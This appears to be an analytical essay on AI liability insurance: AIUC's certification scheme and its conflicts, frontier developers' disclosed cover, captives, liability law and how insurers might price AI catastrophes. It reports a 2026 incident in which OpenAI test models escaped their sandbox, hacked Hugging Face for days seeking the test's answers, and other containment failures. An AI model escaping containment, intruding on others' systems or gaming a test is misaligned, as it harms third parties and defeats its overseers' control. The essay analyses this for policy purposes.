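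ElevenLabs has used its certificate to promote itself, as is normal for this kind of certificate. Its head of security and safety told AI News that the company was "leading the industry" in having its safeguards tested. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, says AIUC's typical customer is a young company whose product is stuck in a trial phase because a large buyer's lawyers and security staff won't approve it. The certificate and the policy help the company close the sale.

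Munich Re had been insuring AI systems for seven years by the time the policy came out, and Armilla had been selling liability cover since April 2025, so the policy wasn't really the world's first for AI.

### Do the standard, the audit and the insurance reinforce one another?

AIUC's founders explained the theory behind the scheme in a July 2025 essay, *Underwriting Superintelligence*, and in an interview of the same name on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The standard lists the safeguards a company should have, and the audit checks that they exist. The insurer uses the results to set a price, so a safer company pays less. When an accident happens, the insurer learns which safeguard failed, and AIUC can improve the standard. Insurance Journal (2025) reported AIUC's promise that safer systems would get better terms.

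Parts of this are plausible. Cyber insurers often struggled to verify what customers told them, and an audit would help with that. An insurer that had paid for a hundred mistaken refunds would also know a lot about how to prevent them.

Learning from claims will take longer. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, much faster than a new insurer can collect claims, so for now the revisions must rest mostly on research and on incidents elsewhere. That may work well, but it means the insurance contributes little to the standard, and an independent body could do the same job. Insurers may never have any claims from catastrophes to learn from.

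It is also unclear whether a lower premium will change much. If a large buyer requires a certificate for a $5 million contract, a start-up will get one whether or not it saves $50,000 on insurance. Nobody has yet shown that certified agents cause fewer losses than similar agents without a certificate, and it would take several years of claims data to find out.

### One company writes the standard and sells the cover

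AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate, and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. It also helps customers fix problems before the tests. Each time it refuses a company a certificate, it risks losing a sale. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose ratings proved far too generous before the 2008 financial crisis.

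The outside auditors provide some protection. Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited, says it acts only as an independent assessor and doesn't advise the companies it audits. But the company being certified chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. The company also decides which of its agents to certify, because the standard doesn't define what an agent is. A buyer could easily assume that the certificate covers a different version of the product, or one with access to more data.

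AIUC's founders reply that they have money at stake, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. This is supposed to be an insurer's main advantage over a rating agency, so it matters how much AIUC would lose. Suppose a customer pays $500,000 a year for $50 million of cover, and AIUC keeps a fifth as commission. If the agent causes a $50 million loss, the insurers behind the policy pay all of it, while AIUC has already earned $100,000 for agreeing to the cover. AIUC might lose a share of its profits and would certainly have trouble finding insurers to back it in future, which could put a start-up out of business.

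The insurers have a strong reason to check AIUC's judgment. Outsiders probably most need to know whether they do so or simply trust the certificate. If the insurers repeat some of the tests themselves, the certificate has been checked by companies with $50 million at risk; otherwise it is backed by little more than AIUC's reputation.

AIUC also has an interest in the wider debate. Its staff led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which recommends that insurers consider standards and audit reports when choosing customers, and AIUC sells both. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that some in the industry consider the report's warnings overstated for this reason. The report has many outside contributors, including people from Anthropic, OpenAI, the insurer QBE and the broker Aon, but it says that being listed as an author doesn't mean agreeing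 with all of it. Its warning about silent cover also has support from people who don't sell AI insurance. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers weren't modeling or pricing AI risk.

AIUC also has personal ties to Anthropic and METR. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, used to work at Anthropic. Rajiv Dattani, an AIUC co-founder, sits on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer, according to the author notes to an article by Trout and colleagues. If AIUC ever insured Anthropic, it would be assessing a company whose co-founder had invested in AIUC, and perhaps relying on METR's evaluations to do so. None of this is improper. Few people understand both insurance and frontier AI, and they tend to know one another. But outsiders who can't see the evidence would have to trust that AIUC's assessment was independent.

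### Two founders who gave up

Flo and Rudolf, two entrepreneurs, spent a month planning an AI insurance company and then dropped the idea. They explained why on the Effective Altruism Forum, after talking to 15 people in the insurance industry and holding 20 interviews with potential customers. They still thought someone should start such a company.

They had planned to start with AI tools for lawyers. To set a price without claims history, they would have compared the AI's mistakes with those of human lawyers. If assessors couldn't tell the two apart, the insurer could charge for the AI what it already charged for a person. But they found that the size of a loss depends on the value of the case, what the error leads to, and whether the client sues, and has little to do with the AI, so the same false citation could cost nothing or $10 million.

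Several legal start-ups wanted to buy cover immediately, though at least one needed it mainly because a contract required it. Others worried more about their reputation, which insurance can't easily repair. The main obstacle for the team trying to start an insurer was finding a reinsurer to pay the claims. New insurance start-ups typically take 6 to 24 months to find one, and the team had decided to continue only if it could do so in clearly less than six months. No reinsurer agreed to work with them. They also learned that insurers value claims histories above any other evidence and often ignore a new risk until it has caused a large loss.

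Some of this is dated, because AIUC, Armilla and Testudo have all found insurers willing to back them. The founders' lack of backing was therefore partly due to their impatience and lack of contacts, as they admit. Their view that frontier developers would be poor customers has held up better. They reasoned that the biggest AI companies can absorb most losses themselves and know far more about the risk than any insurer, which creates a risk of adverse selection.

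### Would any of these policies cover a frontier developer's own research?

An accident in July 2026 is a good test case for this coverage. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in a sealed environment with their safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that contained them, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the test's answers. They moved through its systems for most of four days. They touched no customer data, but Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen the community's defenses. OpenAI hasn't agreed.

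Munich Re's cover wouldn't apply to an accident like this, because OpenAI hadn't promised anyone that the models would perform at a certain level. Armilla and AIUC evaluate a particular system as a business sells or uses it. A research model with its safeguards removed isn't a product, and a certificate wouldn't describe that version. Testudo insures businesses that use generative AI against lawsuits, and its $9.25 million limit is less than a tenth of what Hugging Face requested.

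AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, comes closest. Since October 2024 it has offered an addition to its cyber policy for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not for businesses that only use a service such as ChatGPT. An underwriter can learn more from a company that controls its own model, although the usual complaint is that developers are too hard to inspect. The listed risks are poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, and breaches of the EU's AI Act, and they don't include a model breaking into another company.

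OpenAI's ordinary policies might cover some of the cost, depending on their wording. After the incident, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised security chiefs to check how their companies' cyber and professional liability policies define a "user". If a user must be an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover a rogue agent's actions. A large developer could also negotiate a special policy without making it public. But none of the new AI insurers advertises a product designed for a frontier developer's own research.

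AIUC's staff seem to agree that this needs a different kind of insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the companies supplying the underlying models, and it suggests a separate mutual for frontier developers. Three of those companies provide the models for over 80% of deployments, so they matter a great deal to the existing policies. But an insurer that excludes these losses has little reason to ask how the companies built their models.

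Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that insurers couldn't evaluate frontier models, because developers were restricting access to the strongest ones and the public tests had become too easy to show differences between models. This left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Companies choose what to certify, so a developer that sells nothing could perhaps still get a certificate for an agent that its staff use to write code. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop AIUC-1, considers the standard most relevant to organizations that already deploy agents at scale, which would include a large AI laboratory. The tests would show whether the agent leaked data or obeyed hidden instructions, but they wouldn't cover a model that the laboratory was training.

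## What cover do frontier developers carry, and would one that sells nothing buy any?

Frontier developers rarely discuss their own insurance. Anthropic had to say something about its insurance in 2026, because a company must describe its risks to investors before it sells shares to the public.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have revealed

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. The company warned investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026) and that its current insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could do (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). One insurer, or even the whole industry,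 might lack the capacity or the expertise to cover such harm (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a prospectus left out, but not easily over one it included, so lawyers tend to list every risk. The warning is therefore weak evidence that any insurer turned Anthropic away. Its mention of expertise still matters, because if insurers don't understand the risk, outsiders wouldn't learn much from their approval, however much money the insurers had at stake.

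Anthropic's more specific disclosures are better evidence of its actual cover. In *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) lists uncapped indemnities, rising costs for directors' liability insurance, a Federal Trade Commission demand for information, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance didn't fully cover.

AI developers commonly indemnify business customers, which means promising to pay their losses if a copyright owner sues over something the model wrote. Anthropic's indemnities have no upper limit, but any insurance policy behind them does. Liability policies also often exclude debts that a company took on by contract and wouldn't otherwise owe. Anthropic is therefore probably backing much of this promise with its own money.

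The settlement ended a lawsuit by authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. It is the largest copyright settlement in history, according to EconoFact. Its size doesn't reveal Anthropic's policy limits. The insurers may have paid up to those limits, or they may have refused part of the claim because policies often exclude deliberate lawbreaking. Either way, Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for a lawsuit about books, which is a much more familiar kind of claim than one about an escaped model. The company could afford the rest, having raised $32 billion by the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor.

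OpenAI's cover is known only from anonymous sources. The Financial Times (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*) reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's settlement, and it was about 0.5% of the nearly $60 billion OpenAI had raised. Carrier Management (2025) reported that both companies were considering using investors' money to pay future settlements.

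Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the Financial Times that insurers didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that build AI models. Insurers could afford a large loss at one company, but not a mistake by one developer that led to claims from many policyholders at once. Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage.

### Why ordinary policies stop short of a catastrophe

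A large technology company usually has several liability policies, each written for a different kind of harm. Wording varies, and a company of Anthropic's size can negotiate its own, but the standard versions work roughly like this:

| Policy | What it mainly pays for | What it typically leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries to other people and damage to their physical property | Lost or corrupted data; in newer versions, sometimes anything involving generative AI |
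| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses when a product or service fails | Bodily injury, and work that the company does only for itself |
| Cyber | Break-ins to the company's own systems, and the claims that follow | Bodily injury, war, and often failures of power or telephone networks |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Lawsuits that accuse managers of running the company badly | Injuries and property damage |

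Suppose a criminal used a developer's model to help make a dangerous virus, and thousands of people died. Only the general liability policy covers deaths. If that policy has an AI exclusion, the insurer will refuse to pay. Many general liability policies also exclude communicable diseases, an exclusion that became more common after the covid pandemic, so the insurer might refuse even if the policy doesn't mention AI.

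Limits matter as much as exclusions. Suppose a developer's policy pays up to $10 million per claim and $20 million per year, and its faulty model costs 20,000 people $50,000 each, or $1 billion in total. Insurers usually treat all claims from the same mistake as one claim, so this policy would pay $10 million, or $500 a person. If a court treated them as separate claims, the yearly limit would still cap the payment at $1,000 a person. Many policies also count defense costs against the limit, which leaves even less for the victims. A company can buy additional policies to raise its total coverage, but even OpenAI's reported $300 million would cover less than a third of the losses.

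Of the four kinds of cover, directors' liability insurance may give an insurer the best reason to ask a listed developer about catastrophic risk, though it seems the least relevant because it protects managers and mostly compensates investors. If a model escaped and the share price fell by a third, shareholders would probably sue, claiming that the directors had misled them about safety. The insurer would have to pay for the defense and perhaps a settlement, so before selling the policy it would want to know whether the company's public statements about safety matched its internal records.

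Going public exposes almost any company to more shareholder lawsuits, though, and its insurers charge for that. The rising cost of this cover at Anthropic therefore doesn't show that insurers have found anything alarming.

### How large companies insure themselves

A developer can also use a captive, an in-house insurer that collects premiums from its parent company and pays the parent's claims. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyberattacks and social media, and OpenAI discussed creating one, according to the Financial Times.

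Oil and gas companies pioneered captives about fifty years ago, when ordinary insurers were reluctant to cover disasters such as oil spills. There are now more than 6,000 worldwide. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that they collect about $240 billion a year in premiums, nearly a fifth more than two years earlier. An executive at the insurance broker Marsh expects AI companies to use them heavily for data centers, some of which are bigger than anything insurers have covered before. That forecast is about buildings and construction, so it doesn't show that captives will cover harm done by models.

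Companies use captives mainly to save money, because a captive can invest whatever it doesn't pay in claims for its parent, instead of leaving that money with an outside insurer. The rating agency AM Best says the roughly 150 American captives it rates saved more than $8 billion over five years, an average of over $10 million a year each. A captive can also cover risks that no outside insurer will accept, and it can buy reinsurance directly. An AI developer has the further advantage of not having to show outsiders how it works.

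A captive adds very little protection against a catastrophe. Suppose a developer pays its captive $20 million a year for five years and then has a $500 million accident. Ignoring interest, the captive has $100 million and the developer must find the other $400 million. It would be in the same position if it had kept the premiums in the bank. The Financial Times report also warns that a big claim can drain an underfunded captive.

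Outsiders learn nothing about a developer's safety from its captive insurer. The people who run the captive work for the developer or for a firm it hires, and the developer bears the loss if they misjudge the risk. Governments that license captives check whether the captives can pay claims, and have little reason to ask how the parent trains its models. If the captive buys reinsurance, the reinsurers may inspect the developer, but the outside check then comes from them rather than from the captive.

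A captive avoids moral hazard because a developer that pays for its own accidents has as much reason to be careful as one with no insurance, at least until it runs out of money. Self-insurance is therefore not a sign of recklessness, and it is often sensible for a company as rich as Google. Some proposals would still bar developers from using captives to meet an insurance requirement.

### What a developer without products would buy

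Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two others in 2024. The company announced at the start that it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. It had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025. It doesn't appear to have said what insurance it carries.

Unlike ElevenLabs, a developer that sells nothing has no customers to reassure with an insurance policy. It also gives no indemnities and has no customers to let down with a false answer.

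A developer that sells nothing would still buy some insurance. Its landlord would want general liability cover in case a visitor fell down the stairs, and most American states require cover for injured workers. Investors often ask young companies for directors' liability insurance, and sometimes for a policy on the founders' lives. Such a company could be properly insured by ordinary standards even if an insurer had asked more about a founder's health than about the company's AI models.

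Product liability law wouldn't give a developer that sells nothing much reason to buy more cover. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI, and people injured by a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was careless. But a maker isn't liable if it never put the product on the market or into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU for business, so a developer whose staff used an unreleased model in a Paris office could conceivably fall under the directive, though one that keeps its models in California probably wouldn't.

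A developer that sells nothing could still be liable to strangers if thieves stole a model and used it for crime, an employee misused one, or a model escaped from a test.

If thieves stole a model and used it to cause harm, the victims would have to show that the developer guarded it carelessly and should have foreseen what thieves would do with it. Courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime. American courts also generally don't let strangers recover purely financial losses caused by carelessness, so a patient injured when thieves used the model to shut down a hospital would have a better case than a shop that lost a week's sales.

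Employers generally have to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work. An engineer who secretly used a model to rob a bank would be acting outside the job, so to make the developer pay, the bank would have to prove that it had supervised its staff badly. Liability policies exclude the engineer's deliberate crime but often protect an employer that didn't know about it.

An AI agent escaping from a test used to be the most speculative of these dangers. The legal research institute LawAI (2026) reports that by late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents.

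### Who was harmed in the 2026 escapes

The OpenAI accident is relevant to a developer that sells nothing because it happened during internal testing. Garlick's *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company* reports that the agent combined a recently released model with a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI would have had the unreleased model, and a reason to test it, even if it had never sold anything.

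Hugging Face was the main victim. It had to investigate about 17,000 actions inside its systems, and an intrusion like this also means repairs, new passwords and lost working time. OpenAI later reported that the agent had also entered four accounts at four outside services, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. The agent used two of them to further the attack and only read the contents of the other two. The owners of those accounts might also have claims, though probably small ones.

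In Anthropic's first three incidents, two of the three organizations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Hugging Face did detect its intruder, but OpenAI didn't announce that its models were responsible until several days later (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, in *AI Gone Rogue*).

This creates an awkward incentive for an insurer, because victims can't sue if they don't know that anything happened or who did it. Suppose two developers each cause ten such intrusions, each with $5 million in damages. One tells all its victims, and its insurer might pay $50 million. The other says nothing, only two victims trace the intrusion to it, and its insurer pays $10 million. An insurer interested only in claims might offer the secretive developer better terms. It would have to consider the chance that a cover-up would come to light later and raise its costs, but that chance may be small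 for a company that discloses very little.

### What the developer might owe

Hugging Face could try to recover its losses under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which allows civil suits as well as prosecutions. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think a developer could be liable for recklessness if it switched off a capable model's safeguards and left it a route to outside networks. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for its test and left one link to a piece of outside software. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left some of them connected.

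They rely partly on older cases in which a program did more than its maker wanted. In 1991 a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program had spread across university and government computers. In 2021 another court let a case continue against Porsche over a remote update that allegedly damaged a car's equipment.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Morris released his program on purpose and Porsche meant to send its update to the car, while nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have decided that a model should enter another company's systems. Even the recklessness provision requires the defendant to have intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and the recklessness concerns the resulting damage. The same law bars victims from suing over negligently designed software. No court has yet decided whose intention counts when an AI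 agent does the hacking.

British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that Britain's computer misuse law dates from 1990 and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offense.

Negligence seems the more promising claim. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm. Legal experts quoted by the Independent Tribune expect most civil cases to depend on this, and say that every new incident makes it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable.

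The rule against claims for purely financial losses could still defeat the case, because nobody at Hugging Face was hurt and no property was physically damaged. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan wants courts to relax this rule when a model causes economic harm by behaving much like a human wrongdoer. He also proposes letting a jury hear such a case even if the victim has no further evidence of carelessness. That would matter most when the developer is secretive, since the company would hold almost all the evidence.

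Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for applying it to advanced AI, as courts already do to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that courts are unlikely to do this under current law if they think AI is socially useful.

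The liability rule that courts choose also affects what an insurer would look for. Under strict liability, the insurer pays whenever the model causes covered harm, so it wants fewer accidents. Under negligence, it pays only if the developer was careless, so good records can save it money even if they prevent no accidents. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, the assessment behind it and the people who approved it, because such records can help defend the companies later. This is nearly the opposite of what lawyers often advise after cyberattacks. If developers follow Cohen and colleagues' advice, underwriters will have records to review, although a developer may write them with a future jury in mind.

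Most such disputes may never reach a judgment. Trout, Kvist and Dattani of AIUC complain in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. They propose a mutual insurer instead, which AIUC might well help to run. Their complaint is still fair, because an insurer can learn very little about escaped models from a confidential settlement.

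### Which policy might pay

OpenAI's general liability policy would probably not help, because standard wording doesn't treat data as property. Its technology errors policy covers services for customers, but this was an internal test. Its directors' policy would matter only if someone sued the managers.

The remaining possibility is the cyber policy, which typically covers claims from others when the company's own security fails. OpenAI could argue that its containment was a form of security and that it failed. The insurer could answer that the policy was meant to cover attacks by intruders, and that this harm came from the company's own software escaping. According to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, standard policies assume that an identifiable person or company did something wrong, and they don't specify who is liable when an agent acts outside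 its instructions. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *When AI goes off-script*, also thinks it is far from clear that an agent's independent act would trigger existing cover.

A victim's choice of legal theory could also affect whether insurance covers the claim. California law forbids insurers to pay for a policyholder's willful acts. If Hugging Face convinced a court that OpenAI had intended the intrusion, it might win its case under the hacking law but lose access to OpenAI's insurance. OpenAI could pay the damages itself, but a poorer developer might not be able to, so its victims would have good reason to allege carelessness instead of intent.

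All of these policies are poorly suited to covering Hugging Face's request for $100 million of computing power. Liability insurance pays damages that the policyholder legally owes, and usually bars the policyholder from settling without the insurer's consent. If OpenAI agreed to the request out of goodwill or embarrassment, it would probably bear the cost itself.

Hugging Face has its own cyber insurance, which might cover its investigation and repairs, again depending on how the policy defines an attack. An insurer that pays such a claim can usually sue whoever caused the loss to get its money back. It could then demand OpenAI's records of the test through the court. An insurer might therefore examine a developer that had never applied to it for a policy.

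### Would it buy cover voluntarily?

Price probably wouldn't stop a company like Safe Superintelligence from buying cover. At the typical cyber insurance rates Trout gives, $100 million of cover would cost between $50,000 and $500,000 a year. An insurer might charge several times that for such an unfamiliar risk, but a company with billions of dollars could still easily afford it.

But a developer that sells nothing would get little from insurance. It can pay for a moderate accident itself, and the losses from a catastrophe would exceed any policy it could buy. Its investors own shares in many companies, so they can tolerate the failure of one without insurance. Applying would also require it to describe unreleased models and security weaknesses to outsiders, which a secretive company wants to avoid and may mind more than paying the premium.

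A developer that sells nothing also has strong reasons of its own to prevent some accidents. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model from its test and restricted researchers' access to it. A company whose only valuable possession is its best model would suffer badly if it had to do the same. A theft would disrupt its work much less, because it would still have the model.

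Suppliers could put some pressure on a developer to carry insurance, even if it has no customers. A laboratory with no products still needs enormous amounts of computing power, and it usually rents at least part of it. The company that owns the chips might fear lawsuits if an escaped model attacked someone from its data center. It could require proof of insurance before renting them out, as a landlord does, and insist that the policy cover escapes from tests. But it would risk losing a very large customer to a less demanding competitor, so it would probably require this only if it thought the danger to itself was real.

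## Can an insurer price an AI catastrophe that has never happened?

Even if a chip supplier insisted that a developer carry cover for escaped models, an insurer would have to price that cover with no past AI catastrophe to learn from. Trout lists the usual rough tests for whether a risk is insurable. The insurer should have many similar customers whose losses are independent. The losses should be accidental, with a definite time, place, cause and amount. The insurer should be able to calculate the chance of a loss, and customers should be able to afford the premium. Insurers do cover some risks that fail some of these tests, such as satellites and nuclear plants, but each failure makes cover scarcer or more expensive.

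### How an AI catastrophe fares on the usual tests

The most obvious problem is that accidents at different developers may not be independent. Suppose an insurer covers ten developers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $500 million loss. It expects to pay $50 million a year on average. If the accidents are unrelated, two or more will happen in the same year only about 0.4% of the time, so $500 million of capital is enough in at least 199 years out of 200. If a single flaw would hit all ten developers at once, the average is still $50 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $5 billion and needs ten times the capital.

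Leung and colleagues looked at a related case, in which many businesses rely on one developer's model and the model fails. Insurers already know how to handle some losses that strike many customers together, such as hurricanes. But a hurricane has an external cause, its damage rises with measurable wind speed, and it hits only some regions, so an insurer can spread its customers across different places. A faulty update to a popular model would reach every business that used it, and there is no equivalent of wind speed. Leung and colleagues conclude that this risk fails three tests of insurability, which are that losses are independent, that they have a maximum, and that coverage is affordable. They think a chatbot's ordinary false answers pass every test.

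Whether the loss is accidental depends on whose point of view the insurer takes. Insurers routinely cover theft, although the thief acts on purpose, because the customer didn't want it to happen. They could treat a stolen model the same way. It would be harder to call a loss accidental if the developer released a model after its own staff had warned that it was dangerous. Leung and colleagues see little moral hazard in insuring businesses against the failure of a model they use, because those businesses don't control how it is built. The developer does control this, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to a policy for the developer.

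An AI catastrophe may be harder than a fire to tie to one place and date. If thieves copied a model in March, sold it in the summer and used it in an attack two years later, the developer and its insurers could argue over which year's policy covers the loss. They might also disagree about whether the stolen model made the attack possible or only saved the attackers some time.

Whether a developer can afford cover depends on the amount. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for about 6% to 10% of the limit each year. He expects nobody would sell much more than $500 million of cover without government intervention. At 8%, $300 million of cover would cost $24 million a year, which a developer that spends billions on computing could pay. The remaining test is whether anyone can calculate the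 chance of a loss, which is needed to judge whether $24 million is a sensible price.

### From counting claims to modeling causes

Insurers prefer to set prices from past claims. If 10,000 similar shops made 200 claims last year at an average of $50,000, the claims cost $1,000 per shop, and next year's price starts from there. This method gives almost no information about a catastrophe that has never happened. If five frontier developers have each worked for five years without one, those 25 developer-years are statistically consistent with any yearly chance per developer from zero to about 12%.

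Smaller incidents are more common, but their trend may be a misleading guide to the risk of a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues estimate that recorded incidents involving frontier AI doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by a factor of 4.5 each year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are getting worse, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

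With no past catastrophe to price from, an insurer can model the causes. It defines an event, lists the paths that could lead to it, and estimates the chance of each step and the resulting loss.

Hurricane insurers began to use this approach widely after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several of them in 1992. A modeling firm uses weather records and physics to simulate tens of thousands of possible storms, including many worse than any on record, and gives each a yearly probability. For each storm, the firm calculates the wind speed at every insured address. It then uses engineering studies and past claims to estimate the damage to each type of building, and applies the policies' deductibles and limits to find what the insurer would pay.

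A toy version with three storms shows how the results become a price:

| Simulated storm | Yearly chance | Insurer's loss | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 in 20 | $20 million | $1.0 million |
| Severe | 1 in 100 | $150 million | $1.5 million |
| Worse than any on record | 1 in 500 | $600 million | $1.2 million |

The average cost is $3.7 million a year. About a third of that comes from a storm that nobody has seen, which an estimate based only on past claims would miss. The insurer can also see that it has a 1.2% chance of losing more than $100 million in a year, and can use that figure to work out how much capital and reinsurance it needs.

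Terrorism models work in a similar way, but their probabilities are much less reliable. A modeling firm lists possible targets and weapons, then simulates the blast or the spread of a poison. Engineers can do this part well because a bomb does much the same damage whoever plants it. The estimated chance of an attack comes mostly from the judgment of security experts, sometimes with game theory to account for terrorists switching targets when one becomes better guarded. According to Trout, underwriters say privately that these models are very uncertain but better than nothing.

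For AI, an insurer might consider the theft of a developer's best model and its use against hospitals. It could estimate a 4% yearly chance that thieves copy the model, a 10% chance that they then attempt a large attack on hospitals, a 25% chance that the attack gets past the hospitals' defenses, and a 20% chance that a court makes the developer pay. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 5,000 chance each year that the developer has to pay. With damages of $5 billion, the expected loss is $1 million a year.

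All four figures are invented, and a real insurer's would be partly guesswork too. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the combined error could reach a factor of 81. If the errors are unrelated, some would probably cancel, and a factor of nine is more typical. The expected loss would then range from about $110,000 to $9 million a year.

Even so, this model is more useful to the insurer than a single guess at the final answer. The insurer can calculate that a security measure that halves the chance of theft would cut expected claims by $500,000 a year. It can also learn from attempted thefts without waiting for a catastrophe. CSIS wants the federal government to build a database of AI incidents, partly to supply missing data on the frequency and size of losses. Such a database would help most with estimating the early steps, such as how often models escape from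 tests or thieves get close to the weights. It would help much less with estimating the final loss, because near-misses stop before that loss occurs.

### What insurers had named and what they had missed

A causal model covers only the paths somebody has thought to include. Trout reviewed how insurers have handled catastrophes and concluded that they do reasonably well with risks they have identified, however uncertain, but very badly with risks they haven't considered.

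The covid pandemic is his clearest example. Life insurers had long planned for epidemics, and European rules required them to hold capital for one. They coped fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses against interrupted trade took heavy losses, because they hadn't foreseen governments closing shops and restaurants for months. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but Britain's Supreme Court ruled largely in favor of policyholders in January 2021. Most American courts sided with insurers. Cyber insurers also hadn't expected a pandemic to increase their claims.

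The life insurers' success may have been due partly to luck as well as planning. Covid mainly killed old people, who tend to have less life insurance than parents of young children. A pandemic like that of 1918, which killed many young adults, would have cost insurers much more. The failure of business-interruption insurers is better evidence that planning matters. They knew that pandemics happen, and some belonged to groups that also sold life insurance, but they had missed one of the ways a pandemic could lead to a claim.

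Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. They continued to do so even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, including the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. The 2001 attacks cost insurers about $32.5 billion, more than any previous event. In response, insurers excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks, insurers offered it $150 million of cover for $6.9 million, more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover.

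Insurers set both prices without carefully estimating the danger. The old price was close to zero because they had hardly thought about the risk. At the new price, 4.6% of the limit, they would break even if terrorists caused a loss as large as the limit at O'Hare about once every 22 years, which is hard to believe of a single airport. Insurers had just lost a great deal of capital and were charging what frightened customers would pay. An AI insurer could make the same mistakes, charging almost nothing to cover a catastrophe until one happens and then charging many times what the risk is worth.

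AI developers themselves warn about catastrophes, so the risk has at least been considered, unlike an attack on the scale of September 11 before it happened. But "a model escapes" is about as specific as "there will be a pandemic". An insurer could include that event in its risk model and still miss how it would lead to a claim.

### What the government asks terrorism insurers each year

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to bring terrorism cover back. The act requires insurers to offer this cover to businesses. If an attack costs the whole industry more than $200 million, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, which is 20% of the insurer's yearly premiums in the types of insurance the law covers. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in those premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the next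 $1 billion, or $400 million in all. The government would pay the other $800 million, then recover some or all of it through a surcharge on commercial policies, depending on the size of the attack.

Because insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's share of terrorism losses, they can sell cover without estimating how much the worst attacks would cost or how often they might happen.

The program also includes a planning exercise. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government copy it for AI. Once a year, the Treasury writes a detailed description of an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind from the southwest. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a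 cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malicious software shuts down a large cloud provider for up to a week. Each insurer looks up which of its customers would be affected, adds up the damage, and works out how much it and the government would each pay. In another scenario, attacks on nuclear power plants would cause more than $240 billion in losses.

All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. More than 700 responded in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's of London. The whole terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

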